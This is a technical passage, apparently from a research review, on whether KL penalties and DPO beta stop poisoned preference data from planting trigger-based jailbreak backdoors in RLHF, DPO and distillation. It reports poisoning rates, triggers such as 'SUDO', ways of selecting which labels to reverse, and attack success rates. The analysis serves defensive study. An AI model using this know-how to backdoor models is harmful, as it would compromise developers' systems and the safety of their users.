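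K3 in the loss is the version popularised by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common alternative to PPO. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, which swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference's choices. Forward KL penalises the policy for abandoning what the reference does, and the rarity of the new behaviour matters much less. For a single choice between a harmful and a harmless answer, with probabilities $p$ under the policy and $q$ under the reference for the harmful one, the optimum satisfies

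$$p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap} = \beta\,(p - q)$$

With a gap of 1 and a reference that answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, the three implementations give these rates of harmful answers after ideal training:

| KL coefficient | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | approaches 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 70% | approaches 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% | approaches 100% |

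A coefficient of 0.3 therefore almost suppresses the backdoor in one implementation but leaves most of it in place in another. Real responses involve many such choices, so the figures are only illustrative.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With K1 in the loss, training was sometimes unstable, and the stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. The reward was a check of the final answer, so these experiments confirm the problem with K1 in the loss but don't test how each version performs with a poisoned reward. When the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do in much large-scale training, none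 of the four versions gives an exact gradient.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), a paper on text generation, reports that some code also replaces negative KL terms with zero. This makes the penalty stronger at the same beta. For the earlier policy that moved from 10% to 50% on response B, it would raise the average KL term from 0.51 to 0.80 nats.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Lambert notes that early PPO code adjusted the KL coefficient during training to reach a target divergence, whereas most recent implementations keep it fixed. When the coefficient is adaptive, the target determines the constraint. If all rewards double, the controller raises the coefficient until the divergence returns to its previous level, so the starting coefficient is a poor guide to the constraint. The final coefficient would be more informative, but *Don't throw away your value model!* notes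 that it is often lost after training.

### Beta in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its beta still depends on the units of reward. Kruzhilov shows that DPO beta corresponds to the KL coefficient divided by a noise scale, which describes how large a reward gap must be before annotators choose consistently. The usual derivation sets this scale to 1. The KL coefficient and the noise scale can't be estimated separately from preference data, so a DPO beta of 0.1 matches a PPO coefficient of 0.1 only if the PPO reward uses the same units.

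Some versions of DPO divide each response's log-ratio by the response's length, and their betas are much larger than those of standard DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts a standard beta of 0.05 by multiplying it by the median response length in the training data. With medians of 364.5 and 272 tokens, the converted values are 18.2 and 13.6.

The conversion is exact only when both responses have the median length. With beta at 18.2, each nat has a weight of 0.61 on a 30-token refusal and 0.05 on a 400-token harmful answer. The two versions of beta therefore differ a great deal when a short refusal is compared with a long compliant answer, as would typically happen with a jailbreak backdoor.

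### Learning rate, steps and adapters

Even after all these conversions, two runs with the same effective coefficient can end at different distances from the reference, because neither may get close to the optimum. Kruzhilov demonstrates this for DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size

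$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start $\Delta$ is 0, so the gradient is $\beta/2$. A smaller beta therefore permits more movement in the long run but also makes each step smaller. If updates become negligible once the gradient falls below some tolerance $\tau$, training stops at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

When beta is below $2\tau$ the policy barely moves at all. Movement peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$ and then declines.

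Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and found that KL from the reference rose and then fell as beta increased. The policy stayed close to the reference at a beta of 0.0005, while measured KL was 0.83 nats per token at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. KL peaked at a beta near 0.003, far below the 0.1 that Pathmanathan and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues used in their poisoning experiments. At 0.1, a larger beta should still keep the policy closer to the reference, although the position of the peak depends on the learning rate and the length of training. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, partly hides this rise and fall because it rescales the gradients.

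Such differences don't show up in the training loss. Kruzhilov compared two runs with betas of 0.01 and 0.02, halving the learning rate for the larger beta. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. On a second dataset, the same setup gave a factor of about 10.

The number of steps matters as much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a penalty, KL divergence under PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, stopping halfway would leave the policy at about a quarter of the final divergence. A run with no KL penalty that stops early can therefore stay closer to the reference model than a long run with a penalty.

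Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also constrain the policy. They freeze the original weights and train a low-rank correction to them, which rules out many possible policies whatever the value of beta. But they restrict the form of the correction more than its size. All of Kruzhilov's runs used LoRA, including the one that reached 0.83 nats per token, so adapters allow large departures from the reference model. Without a matching run that used full fine-tuning, the experiments don't show how much LoRA constrained the policy.

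### Measured KL as the common unit

Measured KL avoids most of these conversions because it shows how far the policy ended up from the reference model. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs had KLs of 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The coefficient alone would not have identified these runs, because the other runs used the same nominal value of 0.05.

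Gao and colleagues provide better evidence for measuring the constraint by the divergence reached. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices and then ran PPO against the smaller ones. When they varied the KL coefficient, the score from the large model depended only on the divergence the policy reached. The penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

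KL divergence works less well for comparing policies across training methods. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is at most about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses. PPO needed far more divergence for a comparable improvement. Some of a policy's movement may have nothing to do with the reward, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

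A backdoor with a rare trigger can greatly change a model's responses to triggered prompts while barely changing the average KL, so two runs with equal measured KL can have very different attack success rates. It is more useful to report the KL on triggered prompts alongside the KL on ordinary ones.

### When KL is the training target

On-policy distillation uses KL divergence to move a student model toward a teacher model, rather than to keep it near its starting point. The student generates responses, the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, and training reduces the divergence between the two. If the teacher has a backdoor, a low divergence on triggered prompts means that the student has learned it.

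Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models. The teachers refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The students saw 1,000 ordinary prompts plus a number of triggered ones equal to between 1% and 10% of that total. Luo and colleagues compared two approximations of the KL loss. The sampled-token version uses only the token that the student actually generated, while the top-*k* version uses the *k* tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. They also tried limiting the size of the sampled-token feedback. With teacher and student both at 3 billion parameters and *k* at 16, attack success rates were as follows:

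| Triggered prompts | Epoch | Top-*k* | Sampled-token | Sampled-token, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 8 | 66.1% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3% | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 5% | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |

The top-*k* loss transferred the backdoor earlier, but the difference disappeared with enough triggered prompts and enough training. Clipping also only delayed the transfer. Luo and colleagues suggest that a token to which the teacher assigns high probability gets direct feedback only when it is selected, which happens more often with top-*k*. They found that agreement between the two models' token choices rose along with attack success, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

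It also matters whose responses the student is trained on. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put triggers in 2% of prompts and obtained an attack success rate of 89% when the student generated the responses, but 53% when they used the same KL objective on fixed responses from the teacher. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a study of models that process images, found that a backdoor appeared later with fixed student responses than with newly generated ones.

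None of these experiments used poisoned preferences or a penalty towards a clean reference, so we can't use them to estimate how well such a penalty works. They do show that a backdoor can spread at very different speeds under two losses that are both described as "KL".

### What a paper needs to report

For another researcher to compare a PPO or DPO setting with their own, a paper needs to give at least:

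- the reference model, and the checkpoint from which the policy starts if it is a different one;
- the coefficient, with its target and final value if it is adaptive, or the DPO beta and any length normalisation;
- for PPO, the typical reward gap between responses to the same prompt, after any normalisation or clipping;
- for PPO, the KL estimator, whether it enters the reward or the loss, and whether the code sums or averages it over tokens;
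- the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, rule for choosing the final checkpoint and rank of any adapters;
- measured KL in nats per response for each seed, with the average response length and sampling temperature, separately for triggered and ordinary prompts.

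## Does the KL penalty keep a poisoned reward model from corrupting a PPO policy?

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiment is the main reason to think the KL penalty might protect the policy. They corrupted a reward model with 0.5% poisoned data but needed about 5% to get a working backdoor into a policy trained with PPO. However, they didn't vary the KL penalty, and several of their results are hard to explain with it.

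### The experiment

Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the chosen responses in the helpful and harmless portions of Anthropic's preference data. They used only the harmless portion for the reward model and PPO. To simulate a malicious annotator, they took a random subset of the harmless comparisons, added the trigger "SUDO" to the end of each prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

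The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer response higher, on about 2,200 test pairs. Low accuracy with the trigger means the attack worked.

| Poisoned share of harmless comparisons | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
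| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The 7B model's accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would notice nothing. A trigger that completely reversed the model's preferences would lower its accuracy to about 26%. With 212 poisoned comparisons, accuracy on triggered prompts fell roughly two-thirds of the way to that level, and with 2,127 it fell 95% of the way. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, had similar effects.

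Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO for one epoch, always with a 7B reward model. The backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at 5% poisoning and was stronger at 10%. At 1% and 4%, the policies mostly answered triggered prompts with stock refusals such as "Please don't do this." For DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues put the threshold as low as 0.5%.

Rando and Tramèr produced a backdoor at a 3% poisoning rate in two ways. Running PPO for two epochs produced one, though it was weaker than the backdoor from 5% poisoning and a single epoch. Poisoning only conversations about murder produced one that worked on that topic but carried over poorly to other harmful requests.

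A later competition used the same recipe with a much higher poisoning rate. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five 7B models trained with 25% poisoned data "to ensure strong backdoors". A clean reward model scored their responses between 1.9 and 3.3 on average without the trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it. Any KL penalty the recipe included didn't prevent the backdoors at this poisoning rate.

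### How strong was the penalty?

Rando and Tramèr's PPO objective includes the usual KL term, with the SFT model as the reference. It also includes a supervised loss on a separate text dataset, which helps the policy keep its other abilities and probably restrains it further. They don't report the KL coefficient, any KL measurements, or how their tuning of the coefficient and the number of training iterations affected the attack.

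The experiments use the public Safe-RLHF codebase. Other runs with this codebase have used KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, which suggests a plausible range but doesn't establish the value used here. The code includes the K1 estimate of the KL divergence in the reward as a penalty, summed over tokens, so the optimal-policy formula applies without conversion.

The sample responses suggest that the constraint was fairly loose. At 10% poisoning, both policies gave only "..." as the answer to several harmful questions that lacked the trigger. If the SFT model gave that answer once in 10,000 samples, a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference on those prompts.

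Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), "out of simplicity", so the reference model had trained on harmful answers to triggered prompts. This may have made such answers more likely under the reference model and reduced the KL penalty for the backdoor. The effect can't have been very large, because models trained only with SFT, on data that was 5% or 10% poisoned, showed no backdoor on new prompts. In a footnote, they say the attack also works when the SFT data is benign, but they give no figures. The poisoning threshold could well be higher than 5% in that case.

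### Evidence against the penalty as the main obstacle

If a reward model consistently scores harmful answers higher, the optimal policy gives them at least as often as the reference does, whatever the KL coefficient beta. At 4% poisoning, the reward model preferred the harmful response in about 70% of triggered test pairs. Yet the policy answered triggered prompts about as safely as ordinary ones, so it showed no backdoor. PPO had made answers to ordinary prompts substantially safer than the SFT model's, so on triggered prompts the policy had apparently also moved away from the reference and towards refusal. A KL penalty would help the attacker in this case by pulling the policy back towards the SFT model's more harmful answers.

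This argument assumes that the reward model scored the policy's own responses as it scored the test pairs from Anthropic's dataset, but it may not have. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their preference data didn't come from the models they were training, and the poisoned reward model may still have given high scores to a short stock refusal after the trigger. In that case, the attack failed because the poisoned reward didn't generalize to new responses, which again has nothing to do with beta.

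The two-epoch run supports the same conclusion. The second epoch at 3% produced a backdoor. It would have changed little if the policy had already reached the balance between reward and penalty after the first. However, Rando and Tramèr don't say whether they kept the coefficient the same in both runs.

The scale of the rewards is a third reason for doubt. In the competition models, the trigger lowered the average score from the clean reward model by 7.6 to 14.9 points. Suppose the reference model answers a triggered prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time and beta is 0.1, the top of the range for Safe-RLHF runs. If the poisoned reward model favoured harmful answers by just 0.7 points, the optimal policy would answer harmfully more than half the time. That margin isn't directly comparable to the measured drops, which come from a clean reward model and from policies trained on far more poison. Still,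 the margin would have to be less than a tenth of even the smallest drop for a penalty of this size to block the backdoor.

The penalty may still have slowed the backdoor's growth, and a much larger coefficient might have stopped it.

### Other explanations for the weak transfer

Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison helps the attacker both by making the reward model favour harmful answers more strongly and by training the policy on more prompts where harmful answers earn a high reward. Their main results can't separate these effects, because the same poisoned data trains the reward model and supplies the PPO prompts. The reward model's accuracy explains little of the threshold, since it fell only from 30.4% to 28.2% between 4% and 5% poisoning. The reward gap might have changed more, but their plots don't show its size because they normalised the gaps.

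Two epochs at 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts (about 2,550 versus about 2,130). Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. But the reward model was also weaker at 3%, with 38.2% accuracy on triggered pairs, which could account for the difference.

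The poisoning rate itself could matter because the same network handles prompts with and without the trigger. At 4% poisoning, the policy earns reward for refusing harmful requests on 96% of prompts, and until it learns to distinguish the trigger, it will learn to refuse triggered prompts too. The murder-only attack is consistent with this explanation. It put the same number of triggers into a much narrower set of conversations, so triggered prompts made up a larger share of the prompts on that topic.

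This kind of interference would also hinder exploration, because a policy that has settled on stock refusals seldom produces a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. The attacker's reward would then have to take effect before the policy settled on refusing. A larger KL coefficient might even help the attacker at this stage by keeping the policy closer to an SFT model that still gives some harmful answers. But the second epoch at 3% did produce a backdoor, so the policy can't have stopped giving harmful answers entirely after the first epoch.

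Rando and Tramèr suspected that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to abstain from answering, so they added the helpful portion of the data at 3% poisoning. The backdoor didn't generalise any better. This is some evidence against their suspicion, but the extra data roughly doubled the number of prompts. If they poisoned only 3% of the harmless portion, the share of triggered prompts fell to about 1.5%, which could have cancelled any benefit.

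Exploration is less of a problem for an attacker whose target behaviour is already common. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker wants a PPO-trained model to write longer answers, which raises the cost of running it. The attack, RankPoison, selects which preference labels to reverse. It produced longer answers than random reversals on all three measures of length, and the model's safety remained good. Random reversals had a limited effect on length and made the model noticeably more harmful. Any SFT model already writes some long answers, so PPO has plenty of them to reinforce and the KL penalty for favouring them is low. The experiment compares ways of choosing labels, so it gives no direct evidence about the penalty.

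Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that label noise explains the policy's robustness. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate some bad labels, and it might tolerate malicious ones for the same reason. This doesn't fit the reward-model results very well. The poisoned labels all occur with the trigger, so they aren't random, and the reward model learned the pattern from 212 of them. Noise in the honest labels could still matter indirectly by shrinking the reward gaps the reward model learns.

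The threshold may also come partly from testing the policies with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. If a policy's chance of starting a harmful answer rose from 1% to 40%, it could still refuse every time, then seem to acquire the backdoor suddenly once the chance passed 50%. Repeated sampling from the policies at 3% and 4% poisoning would show whether the backdoor was already growing.

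The explanations aren't exclusive, and separating them would take runs that change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Beta, with the same reward model and prompts, in long runs | The final rate of harmful answers falls steadily as beta rises |
| Too few triggered prompts | Add triggers to the PPO prompts only | The backdoor appears with a reward model that previously failed |
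| Weak poisoned reward | Use a more heavily poisoned reward model with the same PPO prompts | The backdoor appears with few triggered prompts |
| Poor exploration | Start from a policy that answers harmfully more often, with the same reference | The backdoor appears at a lower poisoning rate |
| Short training | Add epochs at a fixed beta | The backdoor keeps growing after the first epoch |
| Label noise | Clean up the honest labels | The poisoning threshold falls |

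Only the run with extra epochs has a close counterpart in Rando and Tramèr's results, and that counterpart supports short training as part of the explanation. They already had a reward model suitable for the third test but didn't use it for PPO. This 13B model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 29.5% at 3% poisoning, nearly as low as the 7B model's at 5%.

### Poisoned rewards without a KL coefficient

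Transfer can also fail when there is no KL penalty. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group positively or negatively. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-*n* sampling with 32 responses per prompt, fine-tuned the policy on those the poisoned reward model picked, and repeated this for three rounds. This method has no KL coefficient and no fixed reference model.

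Selection limits how far the policy can move because picking the best of *n* responses can't make any response more than *n* times as likely, however large its reward. Under PPO, a large enough reward gap can overcome any fixed beta. The selection limit multiplies with each round, so if fine-tuning reproduced the selected responses perfectly, two rounds of best-of-32 would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, and three rounds to best-of-32,768. The table applies the best-of-*n* formula from the previous section and assumes the reward model always ranks the attacker's behaviour first.

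| Rounds | Equivalent *n* | Maximum KL from the starting model (nats) | Behaviour's rate, from 0.1% | Behaviour's rate, from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2.5 | 3.2% | 62% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 9.4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single round therefore constrains rare behaviour fairly tightly, but three rounds do so only loosely. A real model may move more or less than this, because fine-tuning on one response per prompt doesn't reproduce the selected distribution exactly.

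Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model on two datasets. They added 2,000 poisoned comparisons (4.6%) to the helpful portion of Anthropic's data and 3,500 (1%) to a larger set of Reddit comparisons. They also added poisoned responses to the SFT data. They used no artificial trigger because the attacker wanted the mentions on every prompt.

An attack counted as successful if the desired mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of responses. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In the model trained on Anthropic's data, positive mentions of refugees rose from 3.1% after SFT to 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% over the three rounds. The other six attacks failed even though no KL penalty was used.

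Two attacks involving Shell, the oil company, on the Reddit data show that a strongly poisoned reward model isn't enough:

| Target | Reward model prefers the poisoned response to the original preferred one | Desired mentions after SFT | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, positive | 88.0% | 31.1% | 93.4% |
| Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The reward model favoured the negative mentions slightly more, but the policy started with far fewer of them. Across all 24 attacks, an attack always succeeded if the SFT model produced the desired mention more than 5.3% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean model that already mentions the target about that often. This supports the exploration account, although the refugees example shows that an attack can succeed from a low starting rate.

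The difference between Baumgärtner and colleagues' 1% and Rando and Tramèr's 5% shouldn't be credited to the missing penalty. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker writes the poisoned responses, gets them into the SFT data and wants the behaviour on all prompts, and each of these makes transfer easier. They expect PPO to be vulnerable as well, because the reward rose throughout their training, but they didn't test it.

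Their appendix reports KL divergences between the token distributions of two sets of text. The symmetric divergence between the preferred and poisoned responses is 0.27 in Anthropic's data and 0.32 in the Reddit data. These figures measure how much the poisoned text differs from clean text, not how far the policy moved from its starting point during PPO.

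## Does a lower beta make DPO easier to poison?

In the most direct test, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with several values of DPO beta and found that lower values produced a stronger backdoor. In the same experiments, the length of training and the attacker's choice of comparisons also had a large effect at a fixed beta.

### The direct test

Following Rando and Tramèr, the attack adds a trigger to the end of the prompt and swaps the two responses. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained low-rank adapters of rank 8 with a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16 and the RMSprop optimiser. They kept beta at 0.1 except when varying it to test its effect. They poisoned 5% of the 42,537 harmless comparisons when testing beta and 4% when testing the number of epochs.

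Lower beta strengthened the backdoor on both measures. The first is the gap between a clean reward model's scores for responses with and without the trigger. This gap alone would be ambiguous, because a lower beta also lets the honest labels move the model further, so the gap could grow just because ordinary answers became safer. The second measure, GPT-4's 1-to-5 rating of how harmful a response is, doesn't have this problem.

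Their explanation that a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference is plausible, but they don't report measured KL, so the experiment shows the effect on the backdoor without confirming the cause.

More epochs also strengthened the backdoor. The table shows the reward gap for Llama 2 7B at beta 0.1, where a larger gap means a stronger backdoor. "Random" means the attacker poisoned randomly chosen comparisons, and "selected" means the attacker used a trained model to help choose them.

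| Poisoned share of harmless comparisons | Random, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2.46 |
| 1% | −0.04 | 0.36 | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 0.41 | 3.02 | 5.42 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.12 | 4.26 | 4.93 | 5.80 |

With 4% random poisoning and the same beta, a developer would see almost no backdoor after two epochs of training but a clear one after five.

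### What beta does in a finite run

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why training length and beta interact. Let $\Delta$ again be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

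A lower beta makes each update smaller because beta multiplies the DPO gradient, but it also lets the policy keep moving for longer because beta appears inside $\sigma$.

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose plain gradient descent trains on one kind of comparison, all the labels agree, and the difference between the two log-probability gradients has constant length. If the steps are small, the gap after an amount of training $T$ satisfies

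$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = \beta^2 T$$

where $T$ is the learning rate times the number of steps times the squared length of that difference. The table gives $\Delta$ in nats for a short run and for one a hundred times as long.

| DPO beta | Short run ($T$ = 100) | Long run ($T$ = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 45.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 62.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 44.3 |

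Lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces movement in the shorter run but nearly triples it in the longer one. Movement peaks at a beta of about $2.9/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.29 in the shorter run and 0.029 in the longer one. Kruzhilov measured the same rise and fall in Qwen3-4B. A beta low enough to remove almost all of the penalty could therefore make poisoning less effective, unless the developer also raised the learning rate or trained for longer.

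RMSprop, like AdamW, rescales the gradients, which largely cancels the beta factor at the front of the DPO gradient. This may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues saw the effect that the theory of the fully trained policy predicts.

A larger beta can also make poisoning easier, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong, including the poisoned ones. Suppose the policy has learned the honest labels, puts the right response 10 nats ahead on ordinary prompts, and applies the same rule when the trigger is present. In the poisoned pairs, the response labeled as preferred is then 10 nats behind. If these pairs make up 4% of the data, they receive 4.4% of the total weight at beta 0.01, 10% at beta 0.1 and 99.9% at beta 1. In the experiment, this effect evidently didn't outweigh the tighter constraint from a larger beta.

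### Random and selected poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that an attacker who picks comparisons at random must poison about 4% to 5% of them to compromise DPO, as with PPO. They report a threshold of 0.5% for an attacker who first trains a model on the clean dataset and then poisons the comparisons that this model separates most clearly.

Such an attacker needs the whole dataset and a model similar to the victim's, and an annotator who sees a small part of the data has neither. Comparisons chosen with one model may also work poorly against another. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

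The 0.5% figure also fits Llama 2 better than the other models. After five epochs, GPT-4 rated the Llama model with 0.5% selected poison at 3.42 and the one with 4% random poison at 3.43. On the clean reward measure, 0.5% selected poison scored lower than 4% random poison on both Mistral (1.62 against 3.01) and Gemma (2.49 against 5.25). At 1%, selected poison scored higher than 5% random poison on Mistral (4.57 against 3.57) and nearly as high as 4% random poison on Gemma. So 1% is a fairer summary across the three models.

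Label noise may explain part of the advantage. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with the honest labels on only about 73% of test pairs. Some of that disagreement is the reward model's error, but some comes from annotators who preferred the more harmful response. An attacker who swaps one of those annotators' labels teaches the model to be safer after the trigger. Selection mostly avoids the pairs with such labels that random poisoning would include.

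DPO was much harder to poison without a trigger, because the reversed labels conflict with clean labels on the same kinds of prompt. On Mistral, an attacker had to reverse 25% of the labels even when choosing which ones to reverse, and this was only as effective as reversing 50% at random. Beta was 0.1 throughout, so a given beta doesn't correspond to a fixed poisoning threshold.

### Is DPO more vulnerable than PPO?

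Pathmanathan and colleagues find no additional vulnerability in DPO compared with PPO when the poisoned examples are chosen at random for both. Their abstract gives poisoning rates of 0.5% for DPO and at least 4% for PPO, about an eightfold difference, but the DPO figure uses selected examples and the PPO figure uses random ones.

DPO may still be more vulnerable than PPO when the attacker selects which comparisons to poison. Rando and Tramèr found that choosing those with the largest reward gap didn't help against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning a reward model before the policy makes PPO more robust to such attacks. But Rando and Tramèr trained mostly for one epoch with an unreported KL coefficient, so the difference could also come from the penalty or the length of training.

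Pathmanathan and colleagues report a better comparison in an appendix. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs at random and used a beta of 0.1 for both PPO and DPO. They trained the reward model and the PPO policy for one epoch each, and the DPO policy for two. The backdoors were similar. The constraint may still have differed, because the PPO penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. The poisoning rate is also well above the threshold for both methods, so both backdoors may have been close to their maximum strength, which would hide a difference in how much poison each method needs.

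Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, compare the methods as well. Their attack uses angry sentences as triggers for violent requests, and they also test Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" trigger as a baseline. They conclude that DPO is more susceptible. The attack success rates with "SUDO" only partly support them:

| Model | Poisoning rate | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
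| Gemma-2B | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 80.0% | 70.3% |

With the angry triggers, DPO was ahead by 3 to 8 points in all four cases. Dutta and colleagues used a DPO beta of 0.1 but don't report a KL coefficient for the PPO runs. A stronger KL penalty under PPO or a reward model that learned the poison less well could produce gaps of this size.

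None of this conflicts with Nika and colleagues' theorem that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves away from the reference model. The theorem relies on an extra term in the DPO loss that Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't use, and for a dataset as large as theirs, it predicts nothing unless the target is extremely far from the reference model.

### When preferences are nearly certain

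A weakness in the DPO loss can make beta less protective than it looks. Azar and colleagues described it in 2023, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If a share $p$ of the labels favour one response over another, the DPO optimum for that pair is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The DPO loss is lowest at a particular log-probability margin between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model. At beta 0.1, that margin is 9.9 nats if 73% of labels favor one response and 46 nats if 99% do. If the labels are unanimous, it is infinite at any beta. Most datasets have only one label for each comparison, so even a close preference can be trained on as if it were unanimous.

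This matters for backdoors because the attacker usually supplies all the comparisons that contain the trigger. If the attacker poisons comparisons at random, the noise in the honest labels carries over, so the labels on triggered prompts may favour the harmful response only about as consistently as honest labels favour the safe one. If the attacker selects clear-cut comparisons, nearly all the labels favour the harmful response. Selection might therefore work partly by weakening the constraint that beta is meant to provide, although the experiments above did not test this directly.

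Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between $\Delta$ and $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. With $\tau$ at 0.1, training aims for a gap of 5 nats even if every label agrees, and reduces the gap if it grows larger. Halving $\tau$ doubles that target. Neither Pathmanathan and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues trained with IPO, so their results don't show how well the limit holds against a backdoor.

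Kruzhilov's later analysis of finite runs makes the problem in DPO look less severe. The gradient fades as the gap grows, so training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. In the simple model above, at beta 0.1, the first hundredfold increase in training takes the gap from 4.4 to 45.7 nats. Another hundredfold increase would only take it to 92. But a gap of 46 nats is already far more than a backdoor needs.

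### An attacker who can reverse only a few labels

Yang and colleagues study log-linear DPO with an attacker who can reverse labels but can't change prompts or add comparisons. They prove that this attacker must fail under certain conditions. The attacker can't insert a new trigger but could exploit a feature that already occurs in some prompts.

In this setting, reversing a label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, wherever the policy currently is. For the attacker's target to be the optimum, the shifts must exactly cancel $g$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target. An attacker who can reverse at most $K$ labels can't do this if

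$$\|g\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the length of the longest shift, and $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). Another version of the condition uses the largest combined effect the shifts can have. Adding a tolerance for near misses makes both conditions harder to satisfy.

For example, let $g$ be ten times as long as the longest shift. If the shifts are all at right angles, the condition rules out attacks that reverse up to 99 labels. That limit falls to 27 labels when $\mu$ is 0.1, and to 9 when $\mu$ is 1. Since $\mu$ depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring the guarantee close to its weakest level. An attack may still fail when the condition doesn't hold, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

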